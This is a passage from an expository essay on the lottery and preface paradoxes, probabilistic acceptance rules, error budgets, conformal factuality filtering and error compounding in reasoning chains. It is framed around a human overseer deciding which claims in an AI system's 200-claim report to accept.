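Other philosophers avoid the paradox by denying that high probability makes a claim acceptable. Those who require normic support or knowledge may still accept the claims for which they have better evidence than the system's record. If the record is all the overseer has, they would reject the whole report. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses at all, and leave the decisions to people who know what is at stake.

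On this view, the overseer never marks any of the 200 claims as accepted, and instead gives each one to its users with a probability of 99%. These probabilities are consistent with a probability of 13% for the conjunction of all 200 claims.

Jeffrey's advice becomes impractical when someone has to reason from many claims at once. Each of the 200 claims may be true or false, so a complete set of probabilities would have to cover 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Assuming that errors are independent reduces this to 200 numbers, but the overseer would then be accepting independence, since they would be using it as a premise without being certain of it. Someone also has to act on the claims, and a nurse who is 99% sure that the right dose is 5 milligrams still has to choose a dose. Jeffrey's advice works best as a rule for how an overseer should pass claims on, and the people who use those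 claims still need a rule for accepting them.

### Living with an inconsistent set

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to accept each claim in a report and also accept that at least one is false. Foley defended inconsistent beliefs of this kind, and David Christensen did so at length in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). An author who gave up every statement in a book to restore consistency would lose hundreds of truths to avoid a few errors. Giving up the belief that the book contains an error would be no better, because the author has good evidence that it does. Makinson also thinks inconsistent beliefs can be rational and sets out criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

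An overseer who follows Kyburg and combines only a few claims at a time can accept an inconsistent set without ever deriving a contradiction, because the derivation needs all the premises together. This answers the usual objection to accepting such a set. The objection is that anything follows from a contradiction, so the overseer would seemingly have to accept every claim, however absurd.

A more serious worry is that people who tolerate inconsistency will have no answer when a critic shows that their claims conflict. They can answer that a conflict is less serious the more claims it takes to produce it. If a set of claims can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. When two claims contradict each other, at least one of them is no more than 50% likely to be true. But with 300 claims that can't all be true, the chances of error need only average one-third of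 1%, so every claim can still be more than 99% likely to be true.

An overseer can use this as a test. With a threshold of 0.99, any inconsistent set of properly accepted claims must have at least 100 members. If the overseer finds a smaller inconsistent set, at least one claim in it falls below the threshold and should not have been accepted.

Suppose the company report gives revenue for each of twelve months and an annual total, and the months don't add up to the total. These 13 claims can't all be true, so at least one has a probability of no more than 12/13, or about 92%. The overseer should suspend acceptance of all 13 until someone has compared them with the accounts, even if each had a probability of 99% before anyone added up the months. The overseer can still accept the other 187 claims unless the mismatch points to a wider fault, such as the system having read the wrong year's accounts.

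## Rules that let accepted claims be combined, and what they cost

Under Kyburg's approach to long reports, the overseer must track how many claims each conclusion depends on. Many philosophers would prefer a rule that lets people combine accepted claims freely without ever reaching a contradiction. Normic support allows this, but it relies on judgements about what is normal. A rule based only on logic and probability would be easier to automate, and several philosophers have looked for one.

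### Making exceptions to the threshold

The obvious repair is to keep the threshold but make an exception for claims that resemble lottery tickets. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, examine three versions. In each, the overseer refuses a highly probable claim if it belongs to a certain kind of set of highly probable claims:

- a set whose members can't all be true, although any smaller selection from it could be (Pollock, 1995);
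- a set whose conjunction isn't highly probable (Ryan, 1996);
- a set in which each claim stops being highly probable if one assumes that all the others are true (Douven, 2002).

All three versions give the right answer for lottery tickets, but they also exclude nearly everything else. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure that a supplier left in April, and knows that a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets is being held somewhere. For each ticket, consider the claim "either the supplier didn't leave in April or this ticket will lose". Each of these 1,000 claims is at least 99.9% probable, because each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. But if the supplier did leave in April, the claims together imply that every ticket will lose, which is impossible. The claim about the supplier therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable claims. The same argument works for any claim that is less than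 certain, so under all three versions the overseer can accept only certainties. Pollock's full proposal also requires claims to be "projectible", but Douven and Williamson object that he never properly defined the term.

Douven and Williamson prove that adding more conditions cannot block the trick if the conditions are stated purely in terms of logic and probability and there are finitely many equally likely possibilities. If such a rule lets people accept even one claim with a probability below 1, and lets them conjoin whatever they accept, then it also permits them to accept a contradiction.

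Suppose an AI system reports twelve monthly revenue figures and an annual total that doesn't match their sum. The overseer knows that exactly one of the 13 figures is wrong and has no reason to suspect one more than another. A rule that permits accepting the March figure must also permit accepting the April figure, since swapping the two changes no probability and no logical relation. By the same reasoning, the rule must permit accepting each of the 13, though they can't all be right.

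The general proof uses the same swap. A claim with a probability below 1 is false in at least one possibility. Swapping that possibility with each of the others in turn produces claims that the rule has to treat alike. In every possibility, at least one of these claims is false, so their conjunction is a contradiction.

Forbidding only contradictory conjunctions doesn't help. Any 12 of the 13 figures could all be right, so the overseer could still accept 12 together and conclude that the remaining one is wrong. That conclusion has a probability of only 8%, and starting with a different 12 would have led the overseer to reject a different figure.

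*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to Douven and Williamson, argues that their theorem lacks the force they claim for it. It accepts that the theorem precisely describes the claims nobody should accept in a lottery with equal chances. But in most reports, the possibilities aren't equally likely. In the 200-claim report, the probability that every claim is true is 13%, while the probability that any particular claim is the only false one is about 0.14%. A formal rule can treat such unequal possibilities differently. Douven and Williamson would answer that a good rule should at least work in the simplest cases, where the chances are equal.

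### Judging each claim by its own probability

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, reach a similar limit without assuming equal chances. They consider methods for turning credences into accepted claims, and show what happens when a method has to meet these four conditions:

- It works for every coherent assignment of probabilities.
- The accepted claims are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
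- Whether to accept a claim depends only on that claim's own probability.
- If every probability is already 0 or 1, the accepted claims are exactly those with a probability of 1.

Except in trivially simple cases, the only method that meets all four conditions is to accept just the claims whose probability is exactly 1. No claim from a source known to make mistakes is certain, so an overseer who required all four conditions would accept none of the 200 claims. If the second condition also required the overseer to accept either the claim or its negation in every case, no method would meet all four.

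The proof comes from voting theory. Suppose some method meets the four conditions. A committee could use it to combine its members' opinions by treating the share of members who accept a claim as that claim's probability. A theorem closely related to Kenneth Arrow's result about elections shows that, under any voting method with matching properties, the committee accepts a claim exactly when everyone in some fixed group does. Because the method uses only these shares, not who voted for what, it can't favour some members over others. The group must therefore be the whole committee, so the committee accepts only unanimous claims. If the original method ever accepted a claim with a probability below 1, a large enough committee could use it to accept a claim that some members reject, which contradicts this result.

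Majority voting among several checkers has the same problem, because each claim in a report can win a majority even if no checker accepts all of them.

Dietrich and List think the third condition is a good one to give up, because some claims are relevant to others. One alternative is to go through the claims in a fixed order. The overseer accepts a claim if it follows from those already accepted, or if it is probable enough and consistent with them. With the 13 revenue figures and a threshold of 0.9, an overseer who starts with the months accepts all twelve and concludes that the annual total is wrong. One who starts with the total and leaves December until last concludes that the December figure is wrong. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the result can depend on the order, and that a claim accepted by deduction may have a very low or even zero probability. Two other rules use all the probabilities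 at once, so the overseer doesn't have to choose an order.

### Leitgeb's stability rule

The first rule is based on the idea that an accepted claim should stay accepted as the overseer learns more. The threshold rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the overseer checks 100 claims from the system that makes exactly two errors in every 200-claim report, and finds them all true. Each of the other 100 claims is then only 98% likely to be true. With a threshold of 0.985, the overseer has to stop accepting them, even though every check went well.

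*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb 2014) calls a claim stable if its probability stays above 1/2 whatever one learns, provided the new information is consistent with the claim. The overseer picks a stable claim and accepts everything that follows from it. The overseer can then combine accepted claims without contradiction, because they all follow from one consistent claim. If several claims are stable, the strongest lets the overseer accept the most. Staffel notes that the 2014 paper leaves open how the threshold is set in a given context, whereas some other versions of the theory tie it to the strongest claim available.

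When there are finitely many possibilities, a claim is stable if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all those in which it is false combined. The most damaging news still consistent with the claim would eliminate all but one of the possibilities in which it is true, and none of those in which it is false. The claim's probability would then stay above 1/2 only if the one remaining possibility in which it is true were more probable than all those in which it is false combined.

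In a report of n independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the possibilities are the different patterns of true and false claims. The claim that they are all true holds in just one pattern, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. It is therefore stable when that number exceeds 1/2:

0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998

The overseer may accept all the claims, together with their conjunction, if there are 68 of them, but none if there are 69. To accept the first of 69 claims, the overseer would need a stable claim that implies it. Every pattern in which the first claim is false would then lie outside the stable claim, and those patterns have a total probability of 1%. Any single pattern with an error has a probability of at most about 0.5%, which is less than that 1%, so it cannot be inside. That leaves only the all-true pattern, which is not stable because it is slightly less probable than all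 the other patterns together. The most the overseer may accept is that at least two of the 69 claims are true, or, for the full 200-claim report, that at least one is true.

Neither result is very useful. In the first case, the overseer vouches for a report that has a 49.5% chance of containing an error. In the second, the overseer can no longer accept 68 good claims because somebody added one more, which might be unrelated to them. Checking has equally strange effects. An overseer who has confirmed 131 of the 200 claims may not accept any of the other 69, but confirming one more allows them to accept the remaining 68 all at once.

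A more cautious overseer can require the probability to stay above a level higher than 1/2, such as 0.9. Each possibility inside the stable claim must then be more than nine times as probable as everything outside it, and the limit falls from 68 claims to 10. The conjunction of the accepted claims is more probable than before, but adding an eleventh claim still makes all of them unacceptable.

The rule takes into account how errors cluster. For the system that errs only by reading the wrong company's accounts in one report out of a hundred, the rule lets the overseer accept all 200 claims together, which seems right.

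### When an ordinary threshold is enough

The plain threshold rule accepts a claim if its probability reaches a set threshold. Under this rule, some probabilities allow accepted claims to be combined freely. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when this happens in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, assuming finitely many possibilities, each with some probability. For a threshold between 1/2 and 1, the set of accepted claims can contain everything its members together imply, and more than bare logical truths, only if the probabilities have a "step", which is a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones put together.

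Suppose the probability that a lawsuit began in March is 60%, in April 30%, and in May and June 5% each. March is a step because its 60% is more than the 40% for all later months combined. April is also a step because its 30% is more than the 10% for May and June combined. Each step gives a range of thresholds at which accepted claims can be combined. At any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6, the overseer accepts that the lawsuit began in March and everything that follows from this. At any threshold above 0.7 and up to 0.9, the overseer accepts that it began in March or April. But a threshold of 0.65 fails, because "March or May" and "March or June" each have a probability of 65%, while together they imply "March", which has only 60%.

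An overseer who wants to combine accepted claims freely can't set the probability threshold for acceptance only by how much harm errors would do. For 68 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the threshold rule allows free combination up to a threshold of about 0.505. It fails at every threshold between there and about 10⁻¹³² below 1, where the overseer accepts almost nothing. Flaminio and colleagues show that if the strongest accepted claim leaves n possibilities open, its probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). For example, if it leaves nine possibilities open, it must be more than 90% probable.

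New evidence can create a suitable step. Flaminio and colleagues give a condition under which raising one claim's probability to the threshold allows accepted claims to be combined freely. The claim that a whole report is correct always meets this condition. If an audit raised the probability that all 200 claims are true from 13% to 99%, an overseer with a threshold of 99% could combine them freely. But the audit would have to provide evidence about the report as a whole, because a good record for single claims isn't enough.

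### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Lin and Kelly use a rule that Isaac Levi proposed in 1996. The overseer finds the most probable possibility, then discards any other whose probability is less than a fixed fraction of that one's. The overseer may accept whatever is true in all the remaining possibilities. The most probable one always remains, so the accepted claims are consistent, and people may combine them. In a fair lottery, all the possibilities are equally probable, so the overseer discards none and doesn't accept that any particular ticket will lose.

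The rule avoids the sudden change after 132 checks. Information that only eliminates possibilities doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain, so confirming some independent claims doesn't affect whether the others are acceptable.

The problem appears when claims accumulate. Suppose the overseer discards any pattern of true and false claims that is less than one-fiftieth as probable as the most probable pattern. If each claim is 99% likely to be true and errors are independent, a pattern with one false claim is 1/99 as probable as the all-true pattern, because a factor of 0.01 replaces one of 0.99. This ratio is the same for ten claims or a thousand, and patterns with more errors are even less probable. Only the all-true pattern remains, so the overseer accepts every claim and their conjunction. But the conjunction has a probability of 13% for the 200-claim report and about 1 in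 23,000 for a report with 1,000 such claims.

This happens because the rule compares the best pattern with its rivals one at a time. The 200-claim report has 200 patterns with exactly one false claim. Each is improbable, but together they have a probability of 27%, twice that of the all-true pattern. Another 19,900 patterns have two false claims. Leitgeb's rule adds up the probabilities of all these rivals, while the odds rule ignores how many there are.

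If the cut-off is one-hundredth instead, the patterns with one false claim remain, so the overseer can't accept any particular claim. The overseer accepts only that at most one of the 200 claims is false, which has a probability of just 40%.

In *Beliefs and Probabilities*, the legal scholar Clermont (2023) also allows long conjunctions to be accepted, but gives up ordinary probability to do so. Clermont measures how fully the evidence proves a claim, and leaves part of the belief uncommitted when there is little evidence. A conjunction then has the same degree of belief as its weakest member, so a court that finds each part of a story sufficiently proved may accept the whole story. This may suit claims that each have their own supporting documents. But Clermont treats an author's admission that some errors probably remain as a statement of probability, and an overseer who relies on a system's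 1% error rate has the same kind of evidence. If the whole report were given a score of 0.99, readers would not learn from it that 87% of such reports contain an error.

### How to divide the possibilities

Leitgeb's stability rule and the odds rule can each give different results for the same report, depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. This table applies them to the 200-claim report, with a level of 1/2 for the stability rule and a cut-off of 1/50 for the odds rule. The percentages are the probabilities of the accepted claims.

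| Possibilities considered | Accepted under the stability rule | Accepted under the odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular claim is true | The claim is true (99%) | The claim is true (99%) |
| Every pattern of true and false claims | At least one claim is true (almost 100%) | All 200 claims are true (13%) |
| The number of false claims | At most four are false (95%) | At most six are false (99.6%) |
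| Whether the report contains an error | It contains an error (87%) | Nothing |

Under the stability rule, an overseer who considers the claims one at a time accepts each of them, but also accepts that the report contains an error when considering only that question. This is the preface paradox again. The rule prevents contradictions only among answers to the same question, so the overseer may not combine answers to different questions.

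Which claims the overseer may accept also depends on irrelevant details. Staffel points out that Leitgeb, in a 2014 paper, stresses this dependence on how finely people divide the possibilities. Suppose the overseer of a 68-claim report also considers whether a coin will land heads. The all-true pattern splits into two possibilities of about 25% each, and neither is as likely as an error, which has a 49.5% chance. The overseer may then no longer accept any of the claims, and the longest acceptable report drops from 68 claims to 40. If each claim were represented as a draw from 100 equally likely balls, one of which makes the claim false, all the possibilities would be equally likely, as in Douven and Williamson's theorem, and under either rule the overseer could accept only certainties.

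A cleverer rule is unlikely to stop acceptance from depending on the question. In *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, Lin and Kelly prove a series of theorems showing that requiring acceptance to be independent of the question makes acceptance rules trivial.

Whoever splits a report into claims therefore has some control over what the overseer accepts. A supplier who delivers the 200 claims as four reports of 50 makes all of them acceptable under the stability rule, since each report has a 60% chance of being free of errors. Under the odds rule, splitting a single sentence can be enough to get it accepted. Suppose a sentence gives a lawsuit's date, court and outcome, and each detail is independently 99% likely to be right. The whole sentence is 97% likely to be right, so its odds of being false are about 1 to 33, which fails a cut-off of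 one-fiftieth. If the details are separate claims, each has odds of 1 to 99 of being false, so all three pass, and the overseer may then combine them into the original sentence.

Splitting can also lead to a mistake, because an error rate measured on whole sentences doesn't apply to their parts. Suppose someone breaks 60 sentences into 120 smaller claims and still assumes each is 99% likely to be true. The estimated chance that the report has no errors falls from 55% to 30%, though its contents haven't changed. Under the stability rule, the overseer would go from accepting the whole report to accepting none of its claims.

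The overseer should therefore decide how to divide the possibilities before seeing the report, and base the division on the decision at hand. A fund that can tolerate a few wrong figures needs to know how many claims may be false, so the third row of the table suits it. Under the stability rule, it may plan on at most four errors, which has a probability of 95%. A lawyer who wants to use one date in a court filing needs the first row, but its probability of 99% may still be too low. In both cases, the overseer should record the question along with the accepted answer, so that nobody later combines that answer with the answer to a different question.

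## Error budgets for a whole report

Whether the overseer should accept the claims in the 200-claim report depends on how they will be used, even if their probability stays the same. If a pension fund uses each claim for a separate small decision, such as which supplier to phone, a false claim spoils only that decision, and the overseer should accept the claims. If the fund copies all 200 claims into a prospectus and warrants that every one is true, a single false claim exposes it to a lawsuit, so the overseer should not accept them.

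### Losses that add up

When each false claim does separate damage, the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. The fund should expect 198 true claims and two false ones. If it gains G from each true claim and loses 9G from each false one, accepting the whole report gains it 198G − 18G = 180G on average. That average already includes the expected errors, so nothing more needs to be subtracted for the 87% chance of at least one error. The average is also the same however the errors cluster, so the overseer can judge each claim against its own threshold.

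Mayo-Wilson (2024), in *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, proves a similar result for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. Suppose a company tests a cancer drug and also records hundreds of other health outcomes. Many statisticians would ask for stronger evidence that the drug works against cancer, because the company looked for so many other effects. Mayo-Wilson shows that this adjustment is unnecessary if the total value of the decisions is the sum of their separate values. This holds for researchers who want the best worst-case result and, if the hypotheses are independent, for those who maximise expected value.

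Independence matters because evidence about one hypothesis can change the probability of another. If a drug fails in 33-year-old women, it will probably fail in 34-year-old women too. Likewise, an overseer who finds that the system misread one figure in a filing should lower the probability of every other claim from that filing. The overseer can still add up the losses, but has to compare each claim's new probability with the threshold.

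Losses and gains add up only if the decisions don't compete for the same money or time, and if no combination of claims matters more than the claims do separately. Mayo-Wilson's example is a large agency that funds research in unrelated fields. The calls to suppliers also meet these conditions, but the prospectus doesn't, because the fund gains from it only if all 200 claims are true. The probability that the whole report is true therefore has to meet the threshold.

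### Adams's bound

The philosopher Ernest Adams found that if a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, its probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. The conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the limit behind Makinson's "lossy" rule for conjunctions applies to it too.

*Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (Buntine, 1991) builds on Adams's work with a system that tracks error as it reasons, and applies the system to a lottery with a million tickets. If each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, each claim that a particular ticket will lose has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Those chances add up to 1 for the conclusion "nobody will win", so the bound allows that conclusion to be certainly false, as it is when the lottery always has a winner. Nobody can improve on the bound without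 knowing how the errors are related.

An overseer can also work backwards from the bound to set an error budget. To keep the chance of any error in 200 claims to at most 5%, the claims' individual chances of error must add up to no more than 5%. If the budget is divided equally, each claim gets 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so each must be at least 99.975% likely to be true. If errors are known to be independent, this requirement drops only slightly, to 99.974%. But if errors cluster, the budget can be much too strict. The system that reads the wrong company's accounts in one report out of a hundred easily meets the 5% limit, although its claims are only 99% accurate.

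The shares needn't be equal. Suppose again that the system errs once in 400 claims about published accounts and once in 25 about lawsuits. A 5% budget then covers 20 claims about accounts, or one claim about a lawsuit and four about accounts. If looking up the lawsuit in the court's records cuts the chance of error from 4% to 0.25%, the budget can cover another 15 claims about accounts.

Critics of such adjustments ask where the budget should end. A sensible answer is to put claims in the same budget if an error in any of them would ruin the same thing. All the claims in one prospectus therefore share a budget, separate from the one for last year's prospectus. Including every claim a fund has ever read seems absurd. A fund that reads 50 such reports a year receives 10,000 claims, and a 5% limit for the whole year would require each to be 99.9995% likely to be true.

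### Tolerating some errors

Many uses of a report fall between these extremes. Suppose the fund's decision to buy shares would still be sound with up to four false claims. If errors are independent, claims that are 99% likely to be true are almost good enough, because the chance of five or more errors is about 5%. But if errors come in groups of five, an average of two errors per report could mean that 40% of reports contain five. To be safe however errors cluster, the overseer has to limit the average to a quarter of an error per report.

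An even more lenient aim is to limit the average share of accepted claims that are false. The table shows how likely each of 200 equally reliable claims must be to be true to meet each type of limit, set at 5%.

| What the overseer limits to 5% | Errors may cluster in any way | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any false claim | 99.975% | 99.974% |
| Chance of more than four false claims | 99.875% | 99.01% |
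| Average share of false claims | 95% | 95% |

The 200-claim report is well within the last of these limits, since on average only 1% of its claims are false. The overseer may therefore accept all 200, whereas under Kyburg's rule with a threshold of 0.95 they could accept only five together.

Statisticians have names for the two aims. They usually test a "null hypothesis", such as that a drug has no effect, and announce a discovery when they reject it. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false discovery, and the Bonferroni method controls it by dividing the maximum acceptable chance equally among the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the best-known method for controlling it.

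Their method starts with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. With 200 tests and a 5% limit, the statistician sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.00025, the second with 0.0005 and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The statistician then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and announces that result and all those before it as discoveries. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the announced discoveries are false on average.

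An overseer who has a probability for each claim can accept claims in order, starting with the most probable, for as long as their average chance of error stays within a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5%. The overseer accepts all 160 claims about accounts, which have an average chance of error of 0.25%, and can then add 11 claims about lawsuits. Each lawsuit claim has a 4% chance of being false, eight times the limit, but the claims about accounts keep the overall average under 0.5%.

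This makes the rule easy to exploit. A supplier could add 200 trivial truths to the report, such as "the company has a bank account", which would bring the average error down to 0.5% and let all 40 claims about lawsuits pass. The overseer should therefore count only claims that somebody will use.

Mayo-Wilson doubts that either rate measures what people care about, because both treat all hypotheses alike. In a study that looks for genes linked to seven diseases, some errors do more harm than others because the diseases differ in how common and how treatable they are. The surest way to keep either rate low is also to announce no discoveries. Similarly, in a report, a wrong debt figure can do far more harm than a wrong supplier's name, and an overseer who accepts nothing never exceeds any error limit. A 5% limit is reasonable only if somebody has derived it from the losses at stake, including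 those from rejecting true claims.

### Closure in statistical tests

An overseer can use a view of acceptance that comes from statistical testing. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for rules of behaviour that would ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", instead of trying to say whether any particular hypothesis is true. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, in *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, explain how later statisticians combined this approach with R. A. Fisher's use of p-values as evidence.

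Rules that work well for single hypotheses can violate closure, the principle that people know whatever they know to follow from their knowledge. Mayo-Wilson's *Epistemic Closure in Science* (2018) argues that some theories of knowledge widely endorsed in the sciences violate it. According to Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, naive testing can commit a researcher to saying that the data are evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but not evidence that it causes some disease. That conclusion follows from a single premise, and hardly any philosopher would give up closure for such deductions.

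Adjusting for many tests can lead a researcher to accept a specific claim but not a broader claim that follows from it. Suppose the data on lung cancer have a p-value of 0.01. With a 5% limit, the researcher concludes that smoking causes lung cancer. To test whether smoking causes at least one of 200 diseases, including lung cancer, the researcher applies the Bonferroni method, which requires at least one p-value of 0.00025 or less. If the p-value for lung cancer is the lowest, the researcher can't accept the broader claim.

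A method called closed testing keeps the chance of any false rejection within a set limit. Before concluding that smoking causes lung cancer, the researcher must reject the denial of that claim and every joint hypothesis that includes the denial, such as "smoking causes neither lung cancer nor heart disease". As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the method works as long as the test of one joint hypothesis, the one that lists all the true null hypotheses, keeps its own chance of false rejection within the limit. Nobody knows which hypothesis that is, so in practice every test must stay within the limit.

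Conjunction closure can still fail. Suppose a researcher tests three drugs with a 5% limit and gets p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.9. Closed testing with Simes' inequality rejects "neither of the first two drugs works". But it doesn't reject "the first drug doesn't work", because it can't reject "neither the first drug nor the third works". The same goes for the second drug. A researcher who accepts whatever the method doesn't reject would accept that the first drug doesn't work and that the second doesn't work, but reject the conjunction of those claims.

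*Logically-consistent hypothesis testing in the hexagon of oppositions* (2019) uses the term "strong intersection consonance" for the property missing here. Closed testing based on the Bonferroni method avoids the clash because it rejects a joint hypothesis only if it also rejects at least one of its parts. With these p-values, it rejects nothing, so the researcher loses the evidence that one of the first two drugs works.

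### Setting a cut-off on whole reports

An error budget requires very good estimates of each claim's probability. To be 95% confident that a system gets no more than one claim in 4,000 wrong, an overseer would have to check about 12,000 claims without finding an error. A method called split conformal prediction avoids estimating these probabilities by treating the whole report as the unit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced this use of it. An overseer who wants at least 95% of reports to be free of errors could proceed as follows:

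1. Collect past reports, say 99 of them, that resemble the ones still to come, and have people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim a score for how trustworthy it seems. The score could be the model's stated confidence, or how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question again.
3. For each of these reports, find the highest score of any false claim. Keeping only claims that score above this number would have removed every error. A report with no errors gets the lowest possible number.
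4. Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the cut-off.
5. In each new report, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

A new report also has such a number, though the overseer doesn't know what it is. If the report comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 95 in 100 chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case no false claim remains.

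In general, with n labelled reports and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the number in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The chance that a filtered report is free of errors is then at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A 5% error rate requires at least 19 labelled reports, and a 1% rate at least 99. People can save time by checking each report's claims from the highest score downwards and stopping at the first false one.

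The guarantee holds however the errors cluster within a report, and it would hold even if the scores were random. But the usefulness of the filtered report depends on the quality of the scores. With random scores and independent errors, the filter would keep only about five claims from an average 200-claim report, whereas with perfect scores it could keep all the true ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. They checked its answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections by hand and counted unverifiable claims as errors. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no errors. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing roughly half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems,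 it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*.

The method can also allow a fixed share of the claims it keeps to be false, which is close to controlling the false discovery rate. Mohri and Hashimoto found that this helped only a little. It would probably help more in a 200-claim report. When no false claims are allowed, the highest-scoring false claim sets the cut-off, and a longer report is more likely to contain a false claim with a very high score.

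Later work has adapted the method. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) says that Cherian and colleagues (2024) allow a lower guaranteed level for some answers so that the filter removes less, and that Liu and Wu (2024) give guarantees that depend on the context. The paper's own method, for reasoning whose steps depend on one another, reached 90% correctness while keeping at least 80% of the claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) reports 91.7% validity in scientific reasoning against a 90% target, but it gives two different figures for GPT-4's accuracy on the same physics test.

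### What the guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over all reports of the kind used to set the cut-off, so the chance that a particular report is free of errors may be higher or lower. If a fifth of the reports are about banks, the filter could succeed on only 75% of those and still reach 95% overall by succeeding on all the others. An overseer who cares about banks should set a separate cut-off using labelled reports about banks.

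Empty reports also count as successes, because they contain no false claims. If the guarantee is that 95% of reports are free of errors, and the filter removes every claim from a fifth of them, one in 16 of the rest can still contain an error. The overseer should therefore ask how often the filtered reports people use are free of errors.

The average is also taken over possible sets of labelled reports, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, though some of that variation came from testing on only 25 answers. With 99 labelled reports and a 95% target, the true success rate would typically vary by about two percentage points between sets.

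The guarantee fails if the new reports differ from the labelled ones in ways that affect the scores or the errors. This could happen when the developer updates the model or the fund starts to study companies in another country. Moon's adjusted probabilities, similarly, were fitted to one set of questions and did worse on questions from a different collection. The guarantee can also fail if analysts forward only the reports with the most surprising findings, because those may contain more errors than the reports used to set the cut-off.

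A filtered report can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. If the filter keeps "the court ruled against the company" but removes "the company won on appeal", the reader will wrongly think the company lost the lawsuit. Someone who knows the report's purpose has to look for such omissions, because the labels record only whether each claim is true.

The guarantee jointly covers all the claims in one report that pass the filter, so the overseer may combine them. It doesn't cover several reports together. If the fund combines ten filtered reports in one prospectus, Adams's bound guarantees only a 50% chance that all ten are free of errors. To keep the chance of any error in the prospectus to 5%, the overseer has to limit each report's chance of error to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 labelled reports and a stricter cut-off.

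## How doubt grows along a chain of reasoning

A false claim in a report usually spoils only the decisions that rely on it. In a chain of reasoning, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. Suppose the pension fund asks the AI system whether the company can repay its debts. The system converts foreign loans into dollars, adds up what falls due each year, compares the total with forecast revenue, and so on for 100 steps. The fund only needs to know whether to trust the last result.

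### The basic model

If each of n steps has a probability r of being correct, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all the steps are correct is r multiplied by itself n times, or rⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% and 1,000 steps at 99.9%, this gives almost the same result:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

Both chains contain one mistake on average. The arithmetic is the same as for the 200-claim report, but using it to predict whether a chain will succeed takes three assumptions:

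- Mistakes are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more or less likely.
- The system never recovers from a mistake by noticing and correcting it.
- Any mistake is fatal to the conclusion.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a chain can be before its chance of success falls to a given level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(r), which gives these limits:

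| Reliability of each step | Longest chain with a 50% chance of no mistakes | Longest chain with a 99% chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Improving the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it allows chains ten times as long for the same confidence in the conclusion. At either accuracy, an overseer who needs 99% confidence in the conclusion can use chains only about a seventieth as long as an overseer who accepts 50%.

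The formula can predict too few or too many flawless chains when reliability varies. Suppose half of a system's chains concern familiar subjects, where each step is 99.9% reliable, and half concern unfamiliar ones, where each step is 98% reliable. The average is 98.95%, so the formula predicts that 35% of 100-step chains will be flawless. But 52% will be, because the mistakes are concentrated in the unfamiliar half. Now suppose every chain has 99 steps the system always gets right and one it gets right only 40% of the time. The average is 99.4%, so the formula predicts 55%, but only 40% of the chains will be flawless.

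Doubt can grow much less along a chain of reasoning if the system can correct its errors. If a system goes wrong at 1% of steps but has a 10% chance at each later step of fixing the error, its chance of being on the right track levels off at about 91%, however long the chain.

The third assumption matters most when there are few possible answers. Suppose the question is whether the company can repay its debts, and a faulty chain gives the right answer half the time. A 100-step chain with 99% reliability per step then has a 37% chance of being sound throughout, but a 68% chance of ending with the right answer.

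### Hume's doubt and Schechter's argument

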